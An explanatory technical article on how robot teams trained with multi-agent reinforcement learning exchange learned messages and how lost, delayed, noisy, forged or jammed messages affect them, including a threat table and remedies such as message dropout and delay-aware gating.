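# Jamming, forged messages and unreliable links in robot teams that learn to communicate

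## How robot teams learn to communicate, and how messages fail

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is a branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as robots or simulated cars, learn by trial and error to earn reward in a shared environment. In many of these systems, the agents also learn what to send one another over a real or simulated radio link. Engineers have proposed such teams for fighting wildfires, controlling traffic and searching for survivors. In all three settings, messages can be lost, delayed, corrupted or sent by an attacker, and a robot that relies on its teammates' messages may then do something its designers never intended.

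Some robots depend completely on messages from their teammates. In *Heterogeneous Policy Networks for Composite Robot Team Communication and Coordination*, Seraj, Paleja and colleagues (2024) built a simulated firefighting team with two kinds of robot. "Perception" robots have sensors and search the map for fire. "Action" robots can put fires out but have no sensors to find them, so they need messages from the perception robots. The fire keeps spreading while the action robots move. The group also ran the task with two perception robots and one action robot on the Robotarium, a laboratory of physical robots that researchers operate remotely. One perception robot found a fire and sent a message to the action robot, which drove there and put it out.

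### The decision problem

Researchers usually describe such a task as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Decentralised" means that each robot picks its own action, and "partially observable" means that no robot sees the whole situation. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, lists the parts:

- I, the set of agents;
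- S, the set of states, where a state is the true situation (for the fire team, the position of every robot and every fire);
- Aᵢ, the actions open to agent i, with **a** for the joint action of the whole team;
- T(s, **a**, s′), the probability that joint action **a** in state s leads to state s′;
- R(s, **a**), the reward, a single number that the whole team shares;
- Oᵢ, the observations that agent i can receive, and a function O that gives the probability of each joint observation;
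- H, the number of steps, and γ, a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later reward count for less.

Agent i's policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action aᵢ given hᵢ, the history of what the agent has observed and done so far. The goal is to find the set of policies with the highest expected total discounted reward.

Finding that set exactly is infeasible for any realistic team. By Amato's count, a single robot with |A| moves, |O| possible observations and H steps has |A|^(|O|^H) deterministic policies. With five moves, two possible observations (target in view or not) and three steps, one robot has 5⁸, or 390,625, policies, and a pair has about 150 billion combinations. At ten steps, the number of policies for one robot has more than 700 digits. Researchers therefore train neural networks to find good policies instead of searching for the best one.

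Communication gives each robot a second policy, the message policy. In *Certifiably Robust Policy Learning against Adversarial Communication in Multi-agent Systems*, Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2022) write it as ξᵢ, a function from the robot's observation or history to a message for each teammate. The action policy becomes πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ, Mᵢ), where Mᵢ is the set of messages that robot i has received.

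A message does not directly change the environment or earn a reward, and *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016) builds this into its definition of the problem. A message has an effect only through the receiver's action policy. This makes communication hard to learn, because a useful message brings no reward until the receiver responds to it correctly, and a sender that gets no reward will tend to drop the message. Bad messages, like good ones, take effect by changing what the receiver does.

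### One time step

In *TarMAC* (Das, Gervet and colleagues, 2018), each agent takes in its local observation at every step, along with one vector that combines the messages its teammates sent at the previous step. A recurrent network uses these inputs to update its memory, which consists of 128 numbers carried from step to step. It then outputs the agent's next message and a probability for each action.

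Other designs finish the exchange before anyone acts. *A Survey of Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Graph Neural Network-Based Communication* (Cuzin-Rambaud, Matignon and Morge, 2026) describes the general loop as one in which agents observe, communicate, choose an action from the enriched information, and collect the reward. Slow links affect the two designs differently. Agents of the TarMAC kind train on information that is already one step old, but when the exchange has to finish within the step, even a short delay can make a message arrive too late for the action it was meant to inform.

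A robot's recurrent memory condenses everything the robot has observed and received, so a false message can keep influencing it after the step in which the message arrived.

### Training together, acting apart

Most of these teams are trained, usually in a simulator, by an algorithm that can use any information, including the true state and every robot's network. After training, each robot has only its own history and the messages that reach it. The field calls this centralised training for decentralised execution, though Amato knows of no formal definition of it.

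Das and colleagues feed the shared information to a critic, a separate network that estimates Q̂, the team's expected future reward, from the internal states and actions of all agents. Training moves the weights of each action policy in the direction E[∇ log π(aᵢ | hᵢ) · Q̂], which makes an action more likely when Q̂ is high for the agents' joint action. The robots can run without the critic once training ends.

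Foerster and colleagues developed differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), in which the robots' networks pass real numbers directly to one another during training. The receiver's error flows back through the channel and adjusts the sender. In operation, the receiver gets only one bit, which is 1 if the number is above zero and 0 otherwise. To prepare the networks for this, the group added random noise to the numbers during training and found it essential for good performance. Under heavy noise, a value near zero carries almost no information, so learning presumably pushes the values well apart, where rounding them to bits does little harm.

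Training fits the action policy to the messages that occur during training. Sun and colleagues describe the usual arrangement, in which the agents train in a safe simulator with honest messages and attackers appear only after deployment. A standard policy network cannot reject a nonsensical message. It maps any vector of the right length to an action, and training does not constrain which action it produces for messages outside the training range.

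*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* (2025) measures how lost messages affect a team trained on perfect links. The experiments multiply each message by 1 if the link works and by 0 if it fails, so the policy receives a lost message as zeros. In a pursuit task called Simple Tag, the team earned an average reward of 75.9 per episode with perfect links. When the experiments cut links according to distance, the average fell to 19.5 under light loss, 10.9 under medium loss and 1.5 under heavy loss. Rewards varied widely between episodes (the standard deviation around the 75.9 average is 65.3), so the intermediate values deserve little weight, but the drop to 1.5 under heavy loss is hard to dismiss.

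Most of the fall to 1.5 seems to come from the mismatch between training and use rather than from the missing information. A team that had trained with a fifth of its messages dropped at random earned 68.7 under the same heavy loss, with the same links cut. The baseline without communication earned 5.2 with perfect links and 71.2 under heavy loss, although link quality should make no difference to robots that exchange nothing. The test may have fed messages into networks whose message inputs had held only zeros during training, which would be the same mismatch in reverse.

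### What the robots send

The simplest scheme is observation sharing, in which each robot sends its sensor readings. Standen, Kim and Szabo (2026), in *Finding the Weakest Link*, call this approach common but note that limited bandwidth, or limits on a robot's size, weight and power, can make it impractical. It has a security advantage because an engineer can check a reported position against a map. A learned message can't be checked this way without further work, because its meaning arose in training.

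In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), the other method of Foerster and colleagues, each agent chooses a message as well as a move. Its network scores each move in a set U and each symbol in a set M, and the agent takes the best of each, apart from occasional random picks. Scoring moves and symbols separately requires |U| + |M| outputs, instead of the |U| × |M| needed to score every combination. With a small alphabet, an attacker who changes a message can only swap one valid symbol for another, which limits the attack but also makes the change impossible to detect from the message's form.

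Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus (2016), in *Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation*, used vectors of real numbers instead. Their system, CommNet, gives agent j the plain average of the other agents' internal states,

cⱼ = (1 / (J − 1)) · Σ hₖ, summed over all k other than j,

where J is the number of agents. The agents can repeat the exchange several times before they act. In a team of ten, each sender contributes a ninth of the average. That dilutes small errors. It does nothing about large ones, because unless the channel limits the range of values, a false vector ninety times the normal size still shifts the average by ten times the normal size.

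Sukhbaatar and colleagues also found that many of the vectors their trained agents sent were close to zero, so the agents mostly communicated very little. If that pattern holds elsewhere, losing a random message will usually do little harm, but losing one of the few informative messages may seriously hurt the team's performance.

TarMAC replaces the plain average with attention, a learned weighting of the senders. Every message has two parts, a signature kᵢ of 16 numbers and a value vᵢ of 32 numbers. The receiver computes a query qⱼ from its own internal state, and the weight on sender i grows with the match between query and signature:

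αⱼᵢ = softmax(qⱼ · kᵢ / √16), cⱼ = Σ αⱼᵢ vᵢ.

The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. In one demonstration by Das and colleagues, four agents had to find cells of given colours. When agent 2 passed over a blue cell, agent 4, whose goal was blue, shifted its attention to agent 2's messages and later reached the spot. The researchers think the signature likely encoded the cell's colour and the value encoded its coordinates. *Network Topology and Information Efficiency of Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) describes a stricter method, G2ANet, which first decides whether two agents should communicate and only then assigns weights.

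Attention can give weight to messages that never arrived. If the software fills a missing message with zeros, the message's score is 0, and the softmax still gives it a share of the weight. For example, if one message arrives with a score of 2 and two others are missing, the one that arrived gets e² / (e² + 2), or about 79%, and the missing messages get the rest. *Minimizing Communication while Maximizing Performance in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes a variant of TarMAC that avoids this by weighing each message separately and setting the weight of an absent message to exactly zero. The change was made because plain TarMAC had performed poorly or failed to train in some experiments, but it also prevents lost messages from taking weight away from those that arrive.

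For robots with weak radios, Seraj and colleagues compress messages into short binary strings. Each class of robot has its own encoder and decoder, so sensing and firefighting robots can share a code despite their different inputs. The researchers report a 200-fold cut in bandwidth, and they used 16-bit messages in their tests with noise. In such a short string, each flipped bit corrupts a larger share of the message. If each bit has a 1% chance of flipping, the whole message arrives intact about 85% of the time (0.99¹⁶). In *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning*, Pina, De Silva and Artaud (2026) train messages to reduce uncertainty about future states and test them under both tight compression and lossy channels.

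Researchers have not agreed on a best design. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares several families, concludes that the choice depends on the environment, the available computing power and the demands of operation. Unreliable links are a particular concern for methods that route all communication through a central node, whatever form the messages take. Cuzin-Rambaud and colleagues point out that if the team needs this node during operation, the node requires perfect communication with every robot. That might be possible in a warehouse but probably not in a fleet of drones.

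### The usual test tasks

Three small simulations recur throughout this literature.

- **Predator-prey:** agents with a short range of vision move over a grid to find and reach a prey.
- **Speaker-listener:** one agent knows which landmark is the target but cannot move, and a second agent can move but must learn the target from the first one's messages.
- **Traffic Junction:** cars on fixed routes pass through a crossing, each choosing at every step whether to advance or brake, and a single collision makes the episode a failure.

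How much a team needs its messages depends heavily on the version of the task. For one version of Traffic Junction, *Learning to Cooperate and Communicate Over Imperfect Channels* (2023) cites earlier results in which cars avoided crashes in 30.2% of episodes when they sent nothing and 93.0% when they exchanged vectors of 128 numbers. A rerun without messages gave 30.3%. In the original version by Sukhbaatar and colleagues, cars without communication avoided crashes in about 79% to 91% of episodes, depending on the type of network, and CommNet raised that to between 92% and 98%. The benefit grew as the group shortened the cars' range of vision. With no vision, CommNet cars still avoided crashes in 90% of episodes.

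If the cars can do a task well without messages, a jamming test will show little damage, whatever the defence. Robustness results therefore mean little unless the same team's score without messages is also reported.

### Five failures and who can cause them

Security engineers ask whether a message arrives in time to be useful (availability), whether its content is unchanged since it was sent (integrity), and whether it comes from the robot listed as its sender (authenticity). The table applies these properties to a fire report sent to the action robot. The last row is a special case of forgery.

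| Failure | What reaches the action robot | What an attacker needs | Property that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | Nothing | A transmitter within radio range; no key and no knowledge of the networks | Availability |
| Delay | A correct report, after the fire has moved | Radio range, or the ability to hold up traffic | Availability |
| Noise | A report with random errors | Radio range; the attacker does not choose the errors | Integrity |
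| Alteration | A report whose content somebody has changed on purpose | The ability to intercept and change traffic, plus a stolen key if the team authenticates messages | Integrity |
| Forgery | A report that the named teammate never sent | The ability to transmit to the team, plus a stolen key if the team authenticates messages | Authenticity |
| Forgery by a compromised robot | A false report from a real teammate | Control of that robot, including its valid key | None that a check on the message can detect |

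Loss, delay and noise also happen by accident. Seraj and colleagues list hardware failure, electromagnetic noise and jamming as causes of a degraded channel, and the receiving robot may be unable to tell which one it faces. Sun and colleagues argue that natural faults are no worse than deliberate attacks, so a defence that withstands the attacks should cover the faults too. That works only if the attacks it withstands include the fault. For example, a guarantee against altered messages does not necessarily cover a channel that loses every message.

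Standen and colleagues distinguish altering messages from forging them because the two require different access. One attacker intercepts a genuine message and changes it, while the other injects a new one. Cryptographic authentication can expose both if the attacker has no key. It does not protect against a compromised robot because, as Sun and colleagues note, an attacker may hack an agent and alter its messages before the agent sends them.

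Knowledge of the networks matters most to an attacker who chooses the content of messages. A white-box attacker has the trained networks and can calculate which change to which message would most disturb the receiver's choice of action. Standen and colleagues assume a white-box attacker to study the worst case. A black-box attacker can only watch the robots' behaviour or their messages. An adaptive attacker also optimises the attack against the team's defence, so a defence that has faced only random changes remains largely untested.

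A false message can change a robot's action without hurting the team. For example, a robot with two equally good routes to a fire loses nothing if the message makes it switch routes. Standen and colleagues therefore separate an attack's success, meaning that the victim acts differently, from its impact on the team's performance.

Researchers also have to assume some limit on the attacker, since no defense works against an opponent who controls everything. Standen and colleagues limit how far each message may move from the original and how many messages the attacker may change, and they let the attacker target one robot at a time. Sun and colleagues put no limit on the size of a change but assume that the attacker controls fewer than half of the messages a robot receives, C < (N − 1)/2 for a team of N. In a team of ten, that allows four bad messages out of nine. They argue that taking over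 each channel requires resources. Their assumption is reasonable when the attacker has to take over channels one by one, but much less so for a Sybil attack, in which a single transmitter poses as many robots, unless the team has another way to keep the false identities from being counted.

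## Lost, late and noisy messages

Radio links can fail without an attack, such as when a hill blocks the signal, two robots transmit at the same moment, or a robot drives out of range. How much this hurts the team depends on what the action policy receives in place of the message and on whether messages fail one at a time or all at once.

### What the action policy receives

Lost messages are usually replaced with zeros, but a robot with nothing to report may also send a message close to zero. Unless the software adds a flag for "missing", the receiver cannot distinguish a quiet teammate from a broken link. During a burst of losses, the receiver gets the same zeros at every step while the situation changes around it.

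A late message was correct when the robot sent it but may be out of date when it arrives. In *Communication Gain and Delay Cost Under Cross-Timestep Delays*, Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026) let each message take a whole number of steps to arrive. If two messages from one sender arrive at the same step, the receiver keeps the newer one. If nothing arrives, it gets a null message. Messages can still arrive out of order under this rule. For example, if a robot sends a report at step 3 that takes five steps and another at step 4 that takes one, the receiver gets the newer report at step 5 and the older one at step 8. Without a time stamp, it may act on the older report as if it were current.

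Noise distorts the messages the policy receives. If a robot averages the messages of nine teammates, independent errors partly cancel and the typical error falls to a third (1/√9), but an error that affects all nine messages alike does not shrink. Digital radios usually attach a checksum to each packet and discard packets that fail it, so much of the noise on a real link reaches the policy as packet loss.

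### Three reports of one target

Suppose three robots see the same target and each reports it to a fourth, and each message has a 30% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, all three messages fail 2.7% of the time (0.3³). If the failures have a single cause, such as a ridge between the three robots and the fourth, the fourth robot receives nothing 30% of the time. An average of 2.1 reports arrive in both cases, so the two can't be told apart from a test's average loss rate alone.

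Real teams probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose a shared outage blocks every message 10% of the time and all other failures are independent. For each message to fail 30% of the time overall, it must fail 22.2% of the time outside the outages. The chance of losing all three messages is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.222³, or about 11%. If all failures were independent, adding two more robots would lower the chance of losing every message from 2.7% to 0.24%. With shared outages, that chance cannot fall below 10%, because an outage blocks the extra robots' messages too.

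Failures on a single link also cluster over time. Suppose the link is down 30% of the time and each outage lasts ten steps on average. Sending a report on five consecutive steps then reduces the chance of losing it from 30% to about 20% (0.3 × 0.9⁴). If failures were independent, the chance would fall to 0.24%.

Researchers usually simulate bursts of message loss with a Markov model, in which the link is in a good or a bad state and its next state depends only on the current one. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* uses one good state and two, five or seven bad ones. On Simple Tag, the average reward of the team trained on perfect links fell from 75.9 to 72.9, 67.2 and 54.4, a much smaller drop than under distance-based loss. This is weak evidence that teams can cope with bursts, because each episode lasted only 25 steps and the researchers suspect that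 the average loss was too low or the bad periods too short to disrupt the moments that mattered.

### Dropping messages in training

In 2019, Woojun Kim, Myungsik Cho and Youngchul Sung proposed message dropout, the oldest and simplest of these remedies. It drops messages during training so that the robots learn to act without them. At each step, the simulator draws a random number for every message and replaces the message with zeros if the number falls below a chosen rate. The robots act on the remaining messages, and training continues as usual.

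The message loss rate determines how often the robots practise with missing messages. With two teammates and a loss rate of 0.2, a robot gets both messages 64% of the time, one message 32% of the time and none 4% of the time. At a rate of 0.8, it gets none 64% of the time and both only 4% of the time.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* compares three rates with training on perfect links. Each cell below gives the average reward with perfect links, then under the heaviest distance-based loss. Higher is better, so −138 is better than −192.

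| Task | Trained on perfect links | 20% dropped | 50% dropped | 80% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Spread (cover a set of landmarks) | −138.7, −191.9 | −145.4, −140.9 | −137.5, −144.5 | −138.1, −138.0 |
| Simple Reference (guide each other to targets) | 51.0, 4.0 | 54.4, 52.8 | 51.6, 53.2 | 38.0, 34.6 |
| Simple Adversary (hide the target from an opponent) | −6.7, −45.3 | −6.8, −27.3 | −6.6, −7.7 | −6.7, −6.8 |

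In these three tasks, dropping half of the messages during training barely reduces reward on a clean channel and prevents most of the damage from message loss. The best rate depends on the task. Dropping 20% was too little for Simple Adversary, where heavy loss still quadrupled the penalty. Dropping 80% was too much for Simple Reference, where the team lost about a quarter of its reward even when every message arrived. A robot that rarely receives messages in training has little incentive to learn to use them.

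Under the heaviest loss, which the researchers describe as close to no communication at all, the Simple Spread team that trained with 80% dropout scored as well as the ordinary team did with perfect links. It seems to have learned to do the task without messages. That works well for robots that can see enough for themselves, but it would not help the firefighting robots that have no sensors to find a fire.

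Random dropout also gives the robots hardly any practice with bursts of lost messages. At a dropout rate of 0.2, the chance that a teammate's next five messages are all lost is 0.03%. A robot with a recurrent memory may therefore never learn how much to rely on that memory after a long silence.

Communication-constrained priors let the designer choose the pattern of message loss during training. A prior is a function that takes the state of two robots, such as the distance between them, and returns 1 if the link works and 0 if it fails. Message dropout is the special case in which the function ignores the state and returns 0 at random. In tests under medium distance-based loss, training with the matching loss pattern instead of 20% random dropout raised the average reward from −127.6 to −98.0 in Simple Spread and from 73.8 to 107.5 in Simple Reference.

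Oddly, −98.0 is also better than any result in the study on Simple Spread with perfect links. One possible reason is that when links fail with distance, a robot can infer from a missing message that its teammate is far away. Results vary widely between episodes (the standard deviation is about 30 for Simple Spread and more than 100 for Simple Reference), so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The method also changes the reward during training:

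r̃ = r + Σ [α · ι · I₁(m; a) − β · (1 − ι) · I₂(m; a)], summed over all pairs of sender and receiver.

r is the ordinary team reward, ι is 1 for a working link and 0 for a failed one, and α and β weight the two added terms. I₁ and I₂ estimate the mutual information between a message m and the receiver's action a, which measures how much knowing one reveals about the other. Robots earn extra reward for acting on messages that arrived and lose reward when their actions depend on messages the prior marks as lost.

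On Simple Tag, this raised the average reward from 70.3 to 134.7 with perfect links and from 68.7 to 138.0 under the heaviest loss. The researchers credit better use of reliable messages and less influence from lost ones. That explanation fits poorly with the gain under the heaviest loss, where hardly any reliable messages were left to use. Dropout alone had already made the score insensitive to message loss. The extra terms raised the score by a similar amount on every channel, perhaps because they changed how the robots explored during training.

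### Reusing old messages and waiting for late ones

A receiver can keep the last message from each teammate and use it until a new one arrives. Sai Qian Zhang, Qi Zhang and Jieyu Lin built such a buffer into a method called TMC in 2020. They also used it to save bandwidth, since a robot need not repeat a message that has hardly changed. But because silence then normally means that little has changed, the receiver will keep using the old message as if it were current even when packets are lost or the link has failed.

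How long a message stays useful depends on what it describes. If a target moves at one metre per second and the last report is four seconds old, the position in the buffer may be wrong by four metres. If the target is standing still, the same report is still accurate. A buffer should therefore store each message's age along with its content, so that the policy can learn how quickly each type of report becomes outdated.

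Canesse, Goupil and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Communication from Policy*, extend this with a cache that holds every message the team has exchanged in the episode. Each entry carries learned labels for its sender and time step, and an attention network picks out the entries that matter now. In an easy version of predator-prey, teams that sent eight numbers per step took 5.01 steps to reach the prey with the cache and 5.22 without it. The prey in this version never moves, which suits a cache well. The experiment shows that old messages help robots with a short range of vision, but it included no packet loss.

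Waiting can help when messages are late by a fraction of a step. DACOM, which Tingting Yuan and colleagues published in 2023, includes a network called TimeNet that learns how long a robot should wait for its teammates' messages before it acts. Suppose 60% of messages arrive within 50 milliseconds and 90% within 100. A self-driving car that waits 100 milliseconds instead of 50 gets 50% more messages, but at ten metres per second it travels another half metre before it reacts. The best wait is longer when the robot has time to spare, so a learned rule can work better than a fixed one. On a channel without delay, waiting only slows the robot's reaction, so the network has to learn not to wait.

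Delays of several steps call for a different decision, because the robot can't stand still until the message comes. Should it act on an old message or ignore it? Gao and colleagues score each message by its gain minus its cost:

c = V_gain − λ · V_cost.

The gain is the expected future reward with the delayed message minus the expected future reward with no message. The cost is how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change when it receives the delayed message instead of a fresh one from the same sender. An old report of a fire may have a high gain, because the robot would otherwise know nothing, and a high cost, because the fire has since spread. The weight λ sets how cautious the robot is. The fresh message is available only in the simulator, so during training each robot learns to predict the score from the information it will have when deployed. It then requests messages only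 from teammates with a positive predicted score.

The same paper proves an upper limit on the reward that delay on one link can cost:

(2R_max / (1 − γ)) · E[Σ γᵗ · √(Δₜ / 2)].

R_max is the largest possible reward in one step, γ is the discount, and Δₜ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence at step t, which measures how much the robot's action probabilities differ between the fresh and the delayed message. The limit is valid but very loose. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, the total discounted reward always lies between −100 and 100, so delay cannot reduce it by more than 200. Yet a small divergence of 0.02 at every step gives a limit of 2,000. The formula gives designers a reason to reduce Δₜ, but it is of little use for estimating how much reward a particular delay will lose.

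The tests delayed messages by a random one to five steps and had four levels of difficulty. In one task from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of small battles from the computer game, an overseer that has the enemy's location must guide two fighting units. The gain-and-cost method won 87.5% of battles at the easiest level and 63.3% at the hardest. TGCNet, which was designed for instant messages, fell from 63.3% to 49.2%.

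CoDe, a 2025 method built for delay, fell from 58.6% to 24.2%. Surprisingly, it lost to a method that ignores delay. Gao and colleagues had to reimplement CoDe, which may have affected its results. They also ran DACOM without TimeNet, so the comparison doesn't show how well learned waiting works.

The gain-and-cost team also coped with delays it had not trained for. In a navigation task, a team trained at the easiest level scored −1.93 at the hardest, almost the same as the −1.89 of a team trained there. It is less clear how much performance the method loses on a clean channel. The researchers call it competitive when messages arrive instantly, but for that test they switched off the part that predicts the future. A team in the field could do the same only if it knew its link had become fast.

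### Predicting what is missing

The sender runs that prediction module. Before it transmits, a robot forecasts its own next few observations and includes them in the message, so that the message is still relevant when it arrives. When Gao and colleagues removed components one at a time, removing this one hurt performance the most. Performance improved as the forecast lengthened to five steps, the longest possible delay, and declined at ten, where forecasting errors had built up. The sender has the most information about its own situation, but its forecast is useless if the message never arrives. All of these tests assumed that every message would arrive eventually and that requests for messages took no time.

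If messages may not arrive at all, the receiver has to do the predicting. Kafadar, Özaltun and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Aware Prediction for Robust Multi-Agent Coordination Under Communication Loss*, build on an earlier predictor called MARO, by Santos and colleagues. The robots in this system use observation sharing, so the predictor has to fill in sensor readings such as positions and velocities, not learned messages. It works as follows:

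1. A recurrent network takes the last joint observation and its own memory, and predicts how each reading will change in one step.
2. The robot adds the predicted change to the last observation.
3. Where a teammate's reading arrives, the robot uses the real one. Where it doesn't, the robot uses the prediction.
4. The action policy acts on the completed observation.

When no messages arrive for a long time, each prediction builds on the previous one, so errors accumulate. Nothing in the policy's input marks these predictions as guesses, so the policy can't act more cautiously as they get worse.

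MARO learns equally from all training steps, including those in which the robots tried random moves. Kafadar and colleagues instead weight each step by max(0, 1 + λÂ), where λ is set to 1 and Â is the advantage, an estimate of how much better the chosen action was than the policy's average. A step with an advantage of 1 therefore gets a weight of 2, a step with an advantage of 0 gets a weight of 1, and a step with an advantage of −1 or below gets a weight of 0. Their derivation replaces a quantity that varies from step to step with a constant, so the support for this weighting comes mainly from the experiments.

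The largest gain came in a task called HearSee, in which one robot sees the target but not its own position and the other sees the robots' positions but not the target. With every message delivered, both predictors scored about −24. With only 20% delivered, MARO fell to −35.9 and the weighted version to −26.3. With none delivered, the scores were −102.6 and −37.5. In two navigation tasks with two and four robots, the weighted version improved the score by 12% and 10% when no messages were delivered. The reported average improvement of more than 20% in the tasks where MARO performed poorly therefore depends heavily on HearSee.

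In the other two tasks, weighting did not help, and neither predictor did worse when every message was lost. In one of them, speaker-listener, MARO scored −27.2 with full delivery and −27.0 with none. A listener that hears nothing from the start cannot know which landmark is the target, so the robots probably begin each episode with a complete observation, which the predictor then carries forward. If so, "no delivery" here means losing contact after that first observation, and a team that loses contact before it would do much worse.

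Prediction has an advantage over dropout on a clean channel. The action policy trains with perfect links and the robots use the predictor only when data is missing, so adding it doesn't change the score when every message arrives. However, the robots need enough bandwidth to share their observations, and each must run a model of the whole team.

### Falling back on an earlier plan

A robot can also keep following a plan it has already made. In *Learning Communication-Conditioned Generative Policies for Decentralized Multi-Agent Collision Avoidance*, Koirala and Campbell (2026) give each robot a policy that plans a short sequence of moves, carries out the first one, and revises the rest at the next step. The robots learn by imitating an expert that sees every robot's state rather than by reinforcement learning, but the communication problem is the same. Each robot sees only its nearest neighbour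 and relies on learned messages for information about the others.

If the messages stop, the robot continues with the plan it made while it had them, and it can adjust that plan using only what it sees. This is better than making a new plan without messages, because the old plan already takes into account where the other robots were heading.

With messages, 97% of the robots in teams of four reached their goals without a collision. The figure was 31% for a version of the system without communication and 62% for an ordinary imitation policy that never used messages, so robots using only their own observations can do better than 31%.

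Koirala and Campbell switched off all messages for 50%, 75% or 95% of the steps in an episode, with 50 runs at each level. They had not used dropout in training. The success rate declined gradually as the silence increased. In their illustrated example, all four robots still reached their goals at 75%, but only one did at 95%.

The effect of having 75% of steps silent depends heavily on how those steps are arranged. If they are scattered at random, a silence lasts four steps on average, which a plan can easily cover. At 95%, the average is 20 steps. If the silent steps come in one block, a 100-step episode has 75 consecutive steps without messages, and the robots would presumably collide far more often. The group also ran the policy on four small wheeled robots, which swapped places across a square without further training. That run shows that the policy works on real machines with working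 links, but it did not test the fallback.

### Sending less

Shorter messages mainly save bandwidth, but they can also reduce loss. Suppose each bit has a 0.1% chance of flipping and the receiver discards any packet with an error. A message of 64 numbers, at 32 bits each, arrives intact 13% of the time, while a single number arrives intact 97% of the time. Real packets also carry addresses and other overhead, which limits the gain from shrinking the content. With 200 extra bits, the single number arrives intact only 79% of the time.

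In a system like CommNet, a robot sends the same vector that it uses to choose its actions, so limiting each message to four numbers also leaves the robot only four numbers for its own decisions. Canesse and colleagues separate the two in a system called SLIM. The robot's encoded observation goes straight to the action policy, and a second encoder turns it into a small message for the other robots. This should also help when messages are lost, because the robot's view of its own surroundings doesn't pass through the channel, but nobody has tested SLIM that way.

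To compare systems fairly, the group limits each robot to a budget β, with σ · k · d ≤ β. Here σ is the share of the team that receives the message, k is the number of exchanges per step, and d is the number of values in the message. With a budget of 64, a robot could send 64 values to the whole team once per step, or to half the team twice.

On a perfect channel with the full budget of 64, SLIM cars crossed the medium version of Traffic Junction successfully in 97.2% of episodes, compared with 96.0% for CommFormer, a transformer-based system, and 71.0% for TarMAC. As the budget shrank towards a single number, SLIM's performance in Traffic Junction fell slightly, while most of the other systems deteriorated quickly. In the medium version of predator-prey, cutting SLIM's budget from 64 to 8 lengthened the search only slightly, from 12.6 to 13.1 steps.

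MARC, the method of Pina and colleagues, compresses each ten-value message after a robot has produced it. A discrete cosine transform, a standard tool in image compression, rewrites the message as a sum of waves, and the sender transmits only some of the waves' coefficients. The receiver reverses the transform to approximate the original. In these tests, "lossy" refers to this compression. Every message arrives, with distortion that follows a fixed rule and that the robots can learn to work around in training. A lost packet removes the whole message without warning, so the results are weak evidence about how MARC would handle packet loss.

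Win rates fell as compression increased, although the robots still learned the tasks. The cosine transform may not be ideal here. It works well on images because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar, but the values in a learned message have no natural order.

MARC also trains a network to predict each robot's next observation from earlier observations and messages, which pushes the robots to send informative messages. To support this, Pina and colleagues prove that adding messages never increases uncertainty about the next observation. The same is true of any extra information, even if it is useless, so the proof does not show that these messages help. In one StarCraft task, the extra training kept message values roughly between −4 and 4, compared with −10 and 10 without it. The researchers interpret the narrower range as a sign of more precise messages, but it would also make the messages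 easier to corrupt on a channel that adds a fixed amount of noise.

### Simulated loss and real radio

All of these experiments generate losses or delays from a chosen probability, Markov model, distance threshold or range of delays, rather than from recordings of real radio links. Each choice captures only one aspect of radio. Kafadar and colleagues draw failures independently at each step and leave losses that persist over time to future work. Distance-based loss is more realistic in one respect, because a robot can learn to stay within range, but a wall can block a short link while a longer one in the open works well.

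Losses and delays also occur together. Many radios resend a packet until the receiver confirms it or the sender gives up, so a weak link first delays messages and then loses them. A receiver that predicts missing readings and a sender that forecasts its own future would each handle part of this problem. None of these studies combines the two methods on a channel with both faults.

The simulations above leave out loss caused by the team's own traffic, which is perhaps their most important omission. Robots on a shared radio channel interfere with one another, and they have most to send when something happens, such as several of them finding survivors at once. Messages are therefore most likely to collide just when the team needs them. In the simulations, loss and delay don't depend on how much the robots send, so the robots have no reason to learn to take turns or keep quiet. Canesse and colleagues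 list packet loss, latency and competition for the channel among the things their budget leaves out.

For a better test, researchers could drive a team of robots around a building or a forest, record which packets arrive and when, and replay the record in the simulator. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication-Constrained Priors* suggests estimating a prior from such samples when the environment is known and stable, and its matched-training results suggest that this would be worth the effort. However, a recording covers only the routes the robots took. Once training changes where they go, researchers have to model the links again or take new measurements.

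## Jamming and the loss of critical links

Jamming is deliberate radio interference that keeps receivers from decoding messages. It requires no cryptographic key, so message authentication does not stop it. It can also disrupt robots that are not its target. For example, somebody trying to bring down a stray drone near a wildfire could cut off the firefighting robots' communication as well.

### When a message gets through

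A receiver picks up the sender's signal together with everything else on the same channel. It can decode the message only if the sender's signal is strong enough compared with the rest. Engineers express this as the signal-to-interference-plus-noise ratio (SINR):

SINR = P · h / (I + J + σ²).

P is the sender's power and h is the fraction of it that reaches the receiver. I is interference from teammates on the same channel, J is the jammer's power at the receiver, and σ² is background noise.

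Suppose the sender and the jammer transmit with equal power, signals weaken with the square of the distance, and noise and interference from teammates are negligible. If the sender is at distance c from the receiver and the jammer is at distance a, the SINR is (1/c²) / (1/a²), or (a/c)². If the receiver needs an SINR of at least 4, the link works when the jammer is at least twice as far from the receiver as the sender is. With a jammer 100 metres away, a robot can receive messages from teammates within 50 metres. If the jammer is four times as powerful, the robot can receive messages only from teammates within 25 metres.

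Only distances to the receiver matter, so a link can fail in one direction and still work in the other. Suppose robot A is 40 metres from the jammer and robot B is 30 metres further out on the same line. B still receives A's messages because it is 70 metres from the jammer, more than twice its distance from A. A can't receive B's messages because it is only 40 metres from the jammer, less than twice its distance from B. A can therefore report what it sees but gets no answer.

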